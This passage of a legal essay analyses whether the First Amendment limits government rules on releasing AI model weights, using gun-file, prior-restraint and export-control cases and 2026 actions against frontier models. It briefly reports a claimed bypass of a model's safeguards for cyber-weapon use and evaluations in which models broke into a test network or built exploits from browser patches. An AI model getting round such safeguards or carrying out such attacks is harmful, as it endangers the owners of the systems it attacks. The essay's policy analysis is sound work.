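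Users can make a safer argument based on their own speech. Someone who uses a model to draft a pamphlet, translate a speech or make a satirical film is expressing something, whether or not the model is. Coleman's presentation to Kentucky legislators, *AI & the First Amendment* (2026), placed AI in a line of expressive tools that began with the printing press. The Supreme Court has protected people's access to such tools. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although blank paper expresses nothing. Post's example of a licence to use a film projector rests on the same idea.

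A rule on a tool can still be constitutional. Minnesota's tax singled out the press and fell mainly on a few large newspapers. A law on models that can help make biological weapons would not single out speakers in this way. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein expect courts to apply intermediate scrutiny at most. They compare such a law to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which a state may enforce even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

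Under *Ward*, a content-neutral rule on speech must also leave people "ample alternative channels" for communicating. Rozenshtein responds that most people already use AI through a company's servers and do not need the weights. This is a good answer for someone who wants help with a letter, but less convincing for a newspaper that has promised a source never to send certain documents to another company. A company can also refuse a customer, and the government can put pressure on the company, as it did in the dispute that Özden describes.

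The users' claim is therefore stronger the more models a law keeps from them. The newspaper can still run another downloadable model on its own computers if the law stops the release of only a few models with a proven dangerous ability. A ban on all open-weight releases would leave it with no private alternative, and the government would have to explain why a narrower rule would not have achieved nearly as much.

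Users who sued would still need to describe what they want to do with the weights. The gun-file plaintiffs failed to do this for their files. But a newspaper could explain how it would use a model to analyse documents and write articles much more easily than a developer could explain what 70 billion numbers express.

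## May the government stop a release before a court has ruled?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A government that fears a release will therefore want to stop it immediately, while a developer who thinks the restriction is unconstitutional will want to publish before newer models make its model obsolete. Their lawsuit could take years, and a judge has to decide, usually on limited evidence, whether the developer may publish in the meantime. Judges faced this problem with gun files in a federal case that began before Defense Distributed's dispute with New Jersey.

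### The letter about the Liberator

On 8 May 2013 the State Department wrote to Defense Distributed about the files on its website, including those for the Liberator pistol. Officials relied on the arms-export regulations the department had once applied to Karn's disk of encryption code. They reasoned that the files might contain technical data about weapons on the munitions list, and that posting them where foreigners could download them was an export. The company therefore had to take the files down until it had applied for and received approval. Judge Edith Jones quotes the letter in her dissent from the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016). She notes that in almost forty years of such controls, the department had never acted against anyone for posting files online.

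The regulations exempted information already in the public domain, but the department held that a person needed its approval to put information there. Under that reading, the exemption did not help anyone publishing information for the first time. A violation could bring a fine of more than a million dollars and, if deliberate, up to 20 years in prison.

Defense Distributed took the files down and asked which of them the regulations covered. Officials were supposed to answer within 45 days but took nearly two years, then refused to exempt most of the files. The company could apply for a licence, but the department could refuse one whenever it considered refusal "advisable", and no court could review that decision. Meanwhile, anyone could download the original files from The Pirate Bay, a foreign file-sharing site.

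### Permanent harm and temporary harm

Defense Distributed sued in May 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have let it publish while the case continued. To get one, a challenger must show that it is likely to win and that it will otherwise suffer harm that no later judgment can repair. It must also show that this harm outweighs the harm the order would cause the other side, and that the order would not damage the public interest. The trial judge refused the injunction in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (W.D. Tex. 2015).

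The Fifth Circuit affirmed the refusal of a preliminary injunction in September 2016 by two votes to one. Judge Davis reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would deprive the company of its constitutional rights only until it won the case, whereas wrongly granting it would let the company post new files that foreign websites would keep online "essentially forever". The injunction would therefore be permanent in effect for any file posted before the case ended. The company argued that the Liberator files were already on The Pirate Bay, but Davis pointed out that it also planned to publish files nobody had seen, including some for making the main part of an AR-15 rifle on a computer-controlled milling machine.

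Davis ruled against the company on the balance of harm and the public interest, and considered that enough. He did not decide whether the files were speech, whether posting them was an export, or whether the approval requirement was a prior restraint.

The weak point of Davis's opinion is that he weighed the harms without considering who was likely to be right, although the balance of harm depends partly on that. Judge Posner of the Seventh Circuit had put the usual approach into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A judge should grant a preliminary injunction if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the probability that the challenger will win, Hp is the harm to the challenger from a wrong refusal, and Hd is the harm to the other side from a wrong grant. If wrongly releasing a file would be five times as bad as wrongly delaying it, the publisher should get its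 injunction when its chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Under Davis's approach, the publisher would be refused the injunction however high its chance of winning.

Judge Jones argued in her dissent that the court should have considered the merits, and she accused the majority of accepting a "rote incantation of national security". The files were not classified, and Americans could lawfully share them with one another. She thought the department had probably misread both the statute and its own regulations, and that the requirement was a content-based prior restraint. The company had been unable to publish for more than three years, and the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable.

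In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2017), the full Fifth Circuit voted nine to five not to rehear the case. Judge Elrod wrote in dissent (reproduced on FindLaw) that the government had not shown that there was an immediate danger or that the restraint was necessary. She thought the majority had treated the words "national security" as a magic spell.

### From the settlement to the Commerce Department's rules

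The government opposed Supreme Court review in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017), and the Court declined to hear the case in January 2018. That April, government lawyers asked the trial court to dismiss the suit, arguing that printed guns posed a unique threat to world peace and national security. They agreed to settle the same month. The State Department agreed to change the munitions list temporarily and to send the company a letter authorising publication, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019).

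Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle to stop this. On 31 July 2018, four days after the department issued the letter, Judge Robert Lasnik blocked it. He later extended his order for the rest of the case, finding that the states' irreparable harm far outweighed the burden on the company's speech, since it could still share the files by mail or email within the country. Courts had now kept the files offline because publication could not be undone, first at the federal government's request and then against its wishes. In *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (W.D. Wash. 2019), Lasnik set aside the department's decision because officials had not given Congress the required notice or adequately explained their change of mind. He did not base the ruling on the First Amendment.

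In January 2020 the State and Commerce Departments issued a pair of rules that moved most non-military guns, and the files for making them, from the munitions list to Commerce's export regulations. Those regulations do not normally apply to published software and technology, so Commerce added an exception that requires a licence to post a file online if the file is ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine to make a gun, or its frame or receiver. Commerce had treated encryption software similarly in the 1990s. The exception does not cover files that a user must first convert. Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key* reports that the states argued the transfer "would effectively deregulate" gun files.

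A larger group of states sued, and in March 2020 Judge Richard Jones of the Western District of Washington blocked the transfer of the files in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2020). A year later the Ninth Circuit reversed his decision, two to one, in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), because Congress had barred this kind of review for both the State and Commerce Departments' decisions. A 1989 law bars courts from reviewing what the State Department puts on the munitions list. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's decisions from much of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. The transfer was in effect by 1 June 2021, according to Thompson Hine's *Transfer of 3D Printed Gun Technology and Software to the EAR* (2021).

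Eight years after the letter, no court had issued a final ruling on whether the government could require approval before someone posted a gun file. The temporary rulings had determined what Defense Distributed could publish and when.

### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

The Supreme Court moved much faster in *New York Times v. United States* (1971). On 13 June, the *Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. A judge ordered it to stop two days later. On 30 June, the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, would have allowed a restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. The majority needed at least one of their two votes. Justice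 Brennan thought that even the temporary orders had been wrong, because the government had only predicted that harm might follow. Justice Harlan, dissenting, complained that the Court had given itself almost no time to study the documents.

Like a computer file, the Pentagon Papers could not be recalled once published. If irreversibility alone could justify a temporary ban, the Supreme Court should have left the existing ban on publication in place. Under Justice Stewart's test, irreparable damage must also be nearly certain and imminent.

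*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) is the best precedent for a government that wants to stop publication of technical information. Howard Morland, a journalist, had used interviews and unclassified sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb is built, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article. Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that a wrong decision against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

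Davis reasoned similarly in the gun-file case, but Warren's ruling had more support. The Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed the government to seek an injunction against disclosing nuclear weapon designs, while no statute had authorised one against the *Times*. Warren also examined the merits and found that the government had met Stewart's test. The injunction achieved little, because in September a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No appeals court reviewed Warren's ruling, so it is not binding precedent, but it shows that at least one judge would stop a publication when the possible harm was large enough.

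The government could make an argument like Warren's for stopping the release of a model if tests showed that it could help an amateur start an epidemic. If a model were only somewhat better than its predecessors at finding software flaws, officials would need to identify a serious attack that it would soon make possible.

### When waiting decides the case

The fact that a release cannot be undone is still a good reason for a short delay, since a judge who delays a release by two weeks can allow it afterwards. Waiting also gives the parties time to test the model and produce evidence, and an early ruling on a new technology is more likely to be wrong.

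The case for delay gets weaker as time passes. Gun designs from 2013 still worked in 2018, so Defense Distributed lost five years but could still publish something useful. AI developers replace their leading models within months. If a developer won the right to publish a model after five years, the right would have no practical value, and the government would in effect have obtained a permanent ban without having to justify it. Officials also control part of the delay. The State Department took two years to make a decision that should have taken 45 days.

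A judge should also ask how much harm the release would add. If people can already download a model with the same dangerous ability, stopping another one prevents little harm. Davis reasonably answered this objection, because Defense Distributed wanted to post new files as well as old ones. For weights, the government would similarly need to show that the release adds a new danger, preferably with test results comparing the new model with existing ones.

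### The safeguards in *Freedman*

In *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film-censorship decision that Fletcher applied to the encryption licence, the Supreme Court tried to keep delay from determining the outcome of cases. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing a film without submitting it, although the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because of the board's procedure. In the only earlier reported case, a film's distributor had waited four months for a first court ruling and six for a final one.

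The Court allowed a state to require exhibitors to submit films before showing them, but only if the censor either approves each film or goes to court within a short fixed period. In court, the censor must prove that the film is unprotected. The court must decide promptly, and any restraint in the meantime may only preserve the existing situation.

The Court pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a model. It required a trial within a day of the parties setting out their positions and a ruling within two days after the trial. The State Department's system for gun files met none of these requirements.

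Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities can take weeks, while a board can watch a film in two hours. A licensing scheme for weights could therefore reasonably allow more time than Maryland's film board needed, but it would still need a fixed time limit and a court able to understand the evidence quickly.

The government could argue that *Freedman* does not apply to weights at all. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a challenge to Chicago's permit rules for large events in parks, the Supreme Court held unanimously that a content-neutral permit scheme for a public forum does not need the *Freedman* procedures, though it does need standards clear enough for a court to review. The government will cite *Thomas* if a court follows *Corley* and treats a rule on dangerous abilities as content-neutral. *Thomas* also weakens Judge Fletcher's view in *Bernstein* that the government's purpose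 made no difference. A developer could reply that Chicago was sharing out limited park space, whereas a licence for weights would determine whether anyone could publish them at all. That difference is substantial, but no appeals court has applied it to code.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends including First Amendment protections in any licensing scheme for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Congress would give up little by following this advice. Deadlines and court review would protect the scheme if a judge later held that weights are speech. Even if a judge held that weights are not speech, these safeguards would protect developers from arbitrary refusals.

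### Anthropic's models in June 2026

The federal government now reviews some AI models before release, but under unpublished rules. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August. It had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

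The order expressly stated that it did not create a mandatory licence for new models. An article in Just Security argued that the president would have needed statutory authority to create one. Ten days later, the Commerce Department identified a statute it could use.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about Fable 5, which the company had released that week, and Mythos 5, a more capable model offered only to selected users. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (News Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign national access to either model. This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

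Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Commerce had never used either one to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

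The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that a tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The company told AP that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set by statute (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

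On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence he had, what would persuade him to lift the order, and whether open-weight models had the same abilities (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Their questions cover much of what *Freedman* would require the government to settle in advance. At a hearing in July, the head of Commerce's export bureau said that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

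Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded Commerce's authority under the statute. Three days later Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the restriction on Mythos 5, but not from the one on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Legion then dropped its suit, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As in Bernstein's case, the government relaxed its rule before a court could decide whether it was lawful.

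If the letter restrained speech, it would easily fail *Freedman*, because it set no deadline or criteria for lifting the order and did not require the government to go to court. Legion might also have had trouble getting a court to review the letter, because Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Act's exemption had helped defeat the states in the gun-file case. But courts generally keep the power to hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly removed it, and they can sometimes stop an official who acts without legal authority.

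### A request instead of an order

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Officials approved a wider release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The think tank argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. It warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other.

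A government request to suppress speech can violate the First Amendment if it is coercive. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors withdrew the books. The Supreme Court treated this as a system of informal censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban anything. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court repeated that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech.

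A developer would therefore have to prove that it acted because of a threat. The order against Anthropic would be useful evidence, since Commerce issued it only two weeks before OpenAI limited its own release. The developer would also have to show that releasing the model was speech, and be willing to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

### Switching off a service and forbidding publication

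Anthropic kept the weights of both models on its own servers throughout June, so the episode is a poor guide to what would happen if the government tried to stop an open-weight release.

The export statute fits a hosted service less well than it fits weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest target for export controls because they are the technology itself, but Fable's users never receive them. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce treated remote use of software as something other than an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce might cite distillation in response, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model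 on them. But Commerce has written that potential access alone does not count as a release of technology, and the essay doubts that distillation would change this.

Publishing weights does transfer the technology, but a developer has another defence, the exemption for published software and technology. Whether this exemption covers the first posting is debatable, since the State Department once read its own exemption as covering only what was already public. Commerce's exemption seems broader, because Commerce would not have needed to exclude encryption and gun files from it if posting a file for the first time always required a licence. To control open-weight releases in general, Commerce would probably have to exclude weights as well. Its 2025 rule on weights, which it later abandoned, did not do so.

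Acting late is also less risky with a hosted model than with published weights. If officials discover a danger after launch, they can still ask or order the company to switch the model off, and Anthropic switched one off within hours. Attackers may do damage before then, but they cannot keep the model. The government therefore has less reason to require approval before a hosted model launches than before weights are published, when prior approval may be its only effective control.

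A mistaken order also does more harm when it applies to weights. Fable's users got their service back in less than three weeks. An order against publishing weights would be harder to lift, because officials could not reimpose it once the weights were public. They would therefore have a strong reason to let a temporary order continue. A developer who asked a court for permission to publish in the meantime would face the Fifth Circuit's argument that the harm from a wrongful release is permanent. Outside the Fifth Circuit, where that decision is not binding, the developer could ask the judge to assess the merits first, as Jones wanted, and to set an early trial date.

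## Compute thresholds and capability triggers

A rule on releasing model weights has to define which models it covers. Lawmakers can set a compute threshold, which covers every model trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations, or a capability trigger, which covers models that have shown dangerous abilities in tests or that experts expect to have them. If the First Amendment does not apply to weights, courts will probably accept either one, since both are reasonably related to safety. If it does apply, the choice affects whether a court treats the rule as content-neutral and whether the rule restricts too much speech.

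### Counting operations

Engineers can estimate the number of operations in pre-training from the number of weights in the model and the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that weight, so the total is about 6 × weights × tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold of 10^26 that both the Commerce Department and California's legislature chose. Training it on 44 trillion tokens takes about 1.06 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The two models would probably have nearly the same abilities, and a developer that wanted to avoid the rule could stop training at 41 trillion tokens.

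Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), has about 1.1 trillion weights but uses about 55 billion per token. Unused weights require no arithmetic, so pre-training such a model would pass 10^26 operations only after about 300 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for a model of the same size that used every weight. The formula also omits training after pre-training, so a law has to specify whether operations in that later training count.

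### The export rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created a new export control on model weights. Officials argued that advanced models could help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that the control applied to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10^26 operations. It also covered weights that companies produced abroad with controlled American chips, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

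But the rule did not restrict the publication of model weights. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open-weight models, and Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the control excluded weights freely available to the public. A company that needed a licence to send its weights privately to a customer in China could therefore publish them online without one.

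That makes little sense if the only aim was to keep weights from foreigners. Officials may have been trying to respect the First Amendment, as Post inferred from the print exemption for encryption code, or they may simply have valued open models. Either way, the exemption left publishers with nothing to challenge. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule shows that officials thought 10^26 was a workable line for exports, but no court considered whether the government could use it to stop a publisher.

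### Neutral about content, but a loose fit

A compute threshold has a good chance of counting as content-neutral. Officials can apply it by checking training records, without reading anything the model writes. It treats a model trained on Fox News transcripts the same as one trained on the same amount of text from MSNBC. It also leaves officials little discretion, which would help a licensing rule under *Lakewood*. Mark and Scher expect the specificity of an approval scheme to influence whether courts strike it down, and a numerical threshold is very specific.

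Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to a limit on a language model's size, although *Ward* points towards intermediate scrutiny. He considers a compute threshold harder to defend than a rule on dangerous abilities. He thinks lawmakers could restrict hazardous uses with less legal risk, for example by prohibiting AI systems from generating instructions for making illegal drugs.

A developer could also object that the threshold singles out a few rich companies, as Minnesota's tax on ink and paper singled out a few large newspapers. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court accepted special rules for cable companies because cable had features that justified them. The government would need to show that very large training runs create special risks, and that it was not using size to target companies whose models it disliked.

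A content-neutral rule can still fail intermediate scrutiny. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court found that a Massachusetts law keeping people 35 feet from abortion clinic entrances was content-neutral, but unanimously struck it down. Massachusetts had not seriously tried narrower measures, and its evidence of crowding mainly concerned one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, while the law covered clinics across the state. A ban on releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have the same weakness if only some of those models were dangerous.

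The threshold also misses dangerous models that fall below it. A small model trained for biology may be more useful to someone making a weapon than a much larger one trained for conversation. Better training methods make this problem worse. If they halve the operations needed for a certain ability each year, a model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations this year could be matched next year by one that takes 0.8 × 10^26, which the rule would not cover. Someone can also add a dangerous skill to a finished model with far fewer operations than the original training took.

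A court would consider it a more serious defect for a law to restrict harmless models than to miss some dangerous ones. A law that misses some models restricts less speech, and in *TikTok v. Garland* the Supreme Court repeated that the government need not address every part of a problem at once. Large gaps matter mainly when they suggest that the government's stated purpose is not its real one, or that the law will not achieve much.

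### The release conditions in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a capability trigger. It applied to models that took at least 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and to modified versions on which someone else had spent at least $10 million. The text of *SB 1047* prohibited making such a model publicly available only if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm".

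This design avoids much of the problem in *McCullen*. Developers above the compute threshold have to investigate their models, but they are barred from releasing only the dangerous ones. An analysis for the California State Assembly answered complaints that the bill was onerous by pointing out that the threshold exempted cheaper models entirely.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the ones it covered, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This is a sensible policy objection but a weak constitutional one, since covering smaller models too would have restricted more speech. The version that Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended in Lawfare partly addressed the gap by also covering models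 as capable as very large ones.

That version let a developer certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities. A developer that could not certify this had to keep users from exploiting those capabilities, which is probably impossible once the weights are public. The three lawyers thought this would pass intermediate scrutiny because it stopped only releases that a developer could not certify as safe. They accepted that it would become unconstitutional if California rejected certifications without reading them or deliberately set a standard nobody could meet. They thought California could require developers to test whether experts could get a model to design a biological weapon, even if this kept some models off the market. Developers could meet that standard, because a model that lacked the ability would pass even if its safeguards were weak.

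The second step raises a harder question because an "unreasonable risk" of enabling harm may come from what a model does or from what it tells people, and the First Amendment treats these differently. The phrase also gives developers no clear way to know in advance which test results make a release illegal.

### Abilities that a model shows by acting

A capability trigger is easiest to defend when evaluators can observe the ability without judging what a model's writing means. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes such a test. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all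 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

OpenAI probably trained all three models with more than 10^26 operations. If so, a compute threshold at that level would treat them alike. The test clearly separates them. It also fits *Corley*'s distinction between what code communicates to a reader and what it makes a computer do, because evaluators only need to know whether the model took control of the network. A law based on that result would apply in the same way even if the model wrote its notes in a language nobody could read.

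The test conditions affect how a government can use the result in court. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what ordinary users can do through OpenAI's servers. But this is the right condition for a rule on weights, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had planned. The government could use the result as strong evidence of ability, but it would need more evidence to show how often real attacks would succeed.

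Developers already set their own capability triggers. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. The institute's results support that rating for both Astra models. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by another evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The evaluators used different tests, so both can be right. If a law used the word "hardened" without defining it, a developer could reasonably object that it did not know which result counted.

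Judge Krause rejected a similar complaint about vagueness in the New Jersey gun-file case, reasoning that what a file can be used for is a question of fact. But a jury can test a gun file by printing it, while a model's success rate depends on the network, tools and time evaluators give it. Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by having an agency publish the test and the passing score before applying them. The agency would have to replace the test as models improve, since a model beat Zero Energy much sooner than the institute's own staff had expected.

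### Abilities that a model shows in text

Suppose a law forbids releasing any model that can give a novice accurate instructions for making a biological weapon. Evaluators would question the model, and biologists would grade its answers. The law would apply because of what a reader could learn from those answers, so a developer could argue that it is content-based and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the case about training and advice for terrorist groups.

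The government could reply that it is restricting the weights, and that nobody can learn anything from them until someone runs them. This is a good reply to a developer that neither wrote the instructions nor wants to convey them. It works less well against users who claim a right to receive the model's output. Few of them would sue to get weapon instructions, but the ban would also keep them from running the model privately for other purposes.

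Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein think such abilities would almost certainly fall into a category of speech that the government may restrict, such as speech integral to crime. That is too confident, because the cases on instructions for crime depended on what the supplier knew or intended.

Changing the test would not solve the problem. Instead of grading answers, evaluators could test whether novices using the model can complete a difficult laboratory procedure with a harmless organism. This would be much better evidence of danger, because an answer can look accurate and still be useless in the lab. But the model would still work by telling a person what to do. If it ordered the materials and controlled laboratory robots itself, the government could describe the danger as action rather than speech.

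Computer code falls between these cases. Software developers sometimes publish a security fix before their users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model's output is text that a programmer can learn from, but the attack harms its victim whether or not anyone reads or understands the code. *Corley* covers this situation quite well, since DeCSS was also text that worked on a machine. Evaluators may still have to read the output to measure this ability.

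A rule on weapon instructions could survive even strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Humanitarian Law Project* under a more demanding test than *O'Brien*'s. The hard part would be showing that no less restrictive rule would work. If a developer can remove the relevant knowledge by leaving certain papers out of the training data, the law should let it release that version. A narrow rule would name the weapons, specify the capability test, and allow release once the model no longer passes it.

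### When comparable foreign weights are public

An American law against releasing weights does not stop anyone in China, where the best open-weight models are made. Raschka measures how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the distance from the true frontier could be greater.

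The gap in cyber ability is probably wider. Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated it from GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out the following month. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that Kimi roughly matched an Anthropic model from June on three new test networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest test network.

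If Congress now banned the release of models as capable as Ergo, people could download Kimi instead. The ban would burden an American publisher and withhold almost nothing from an attacker, so it should fail intermediate scrutiny as *Junger* describes it. The government might do better before a judge who followed *Corley*, where the publisher lost even though hundreds of other sites offered DeCSS. But those sites offered copies of the same program, and copyright law applied to many of the people who posted them. American law has much less power over a company in Beijing that publishes its own model.

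The government has a stronger argument for banning the release of a model's weights when the model can do something that no public model can. As far as published tests show, no downloadable model can yet break into a network like Zero Energy. If OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra's weights, anyone with enough computing equipment could have that ability at once. If the lag of six or seven months holds, a foreign open-weight model will have it in the first half of 2027. A ban would therefore delay public access by some months, during which companies could use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Lee's Firefox results show how much even a short delay can matter, since those attacks stop working once users install the update.

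An American release could also shorten the lag, because foreign developers could study the weights or train them further. They currently gain little from American open-weight models, since the best Chinese one is about three months ahead of the best American one. They would gain much more from the weights of a leading closed model.

These arguments support a temporary limit better than a permanent one. A ban based on a lead of several months loses most of its justification when the lead is gone. Congress could therefore restrict a model only while its dangerous ability clearly exceeds that of any weights already public. The drawback is that one reckless foreign release would end the restriction for American companies too. But by then the restriction would be preventing much less harm, and the government could still argue for keeping it if the American model was cheaper to run or easier to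 misuse.

A compute threshold cannot show whether an American model is more capable than foreign models whose weights are already public. Foreign developers may not disclose how many operations they used, and models trained with the same number can differ greatly in ability. But anyone can download the foreign weights and run the same test on both models. Even if Congress used a compute threshold, the government would probably need capability tests to prove in court that stopping an American release still made a difference.

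## Duties to secure unreleased weights and bans on publishing them

A rule's constitutional standing depends on what it requires, as well as on the threshold or test of abilities that determines which models it covers. Suppose one law requires a company to guard a powerful model's weights against theft, and another forbids the company to publish them. Both laws keep the weights from outsiders, but the first stops only people the company also wants to stop. The company therefore has a much weaker First Amendment objection to the first law, even if weights fully count as speech. Similarly, a law against burglary does not restrict a novelist's right to publish a manuscript.

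### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", defined as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

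Such a company must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The legislature set no minimum level of security. The company chooses its own practices and breaks the law if it does not follow them. It can change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. It can also black out details that would help an attacker.

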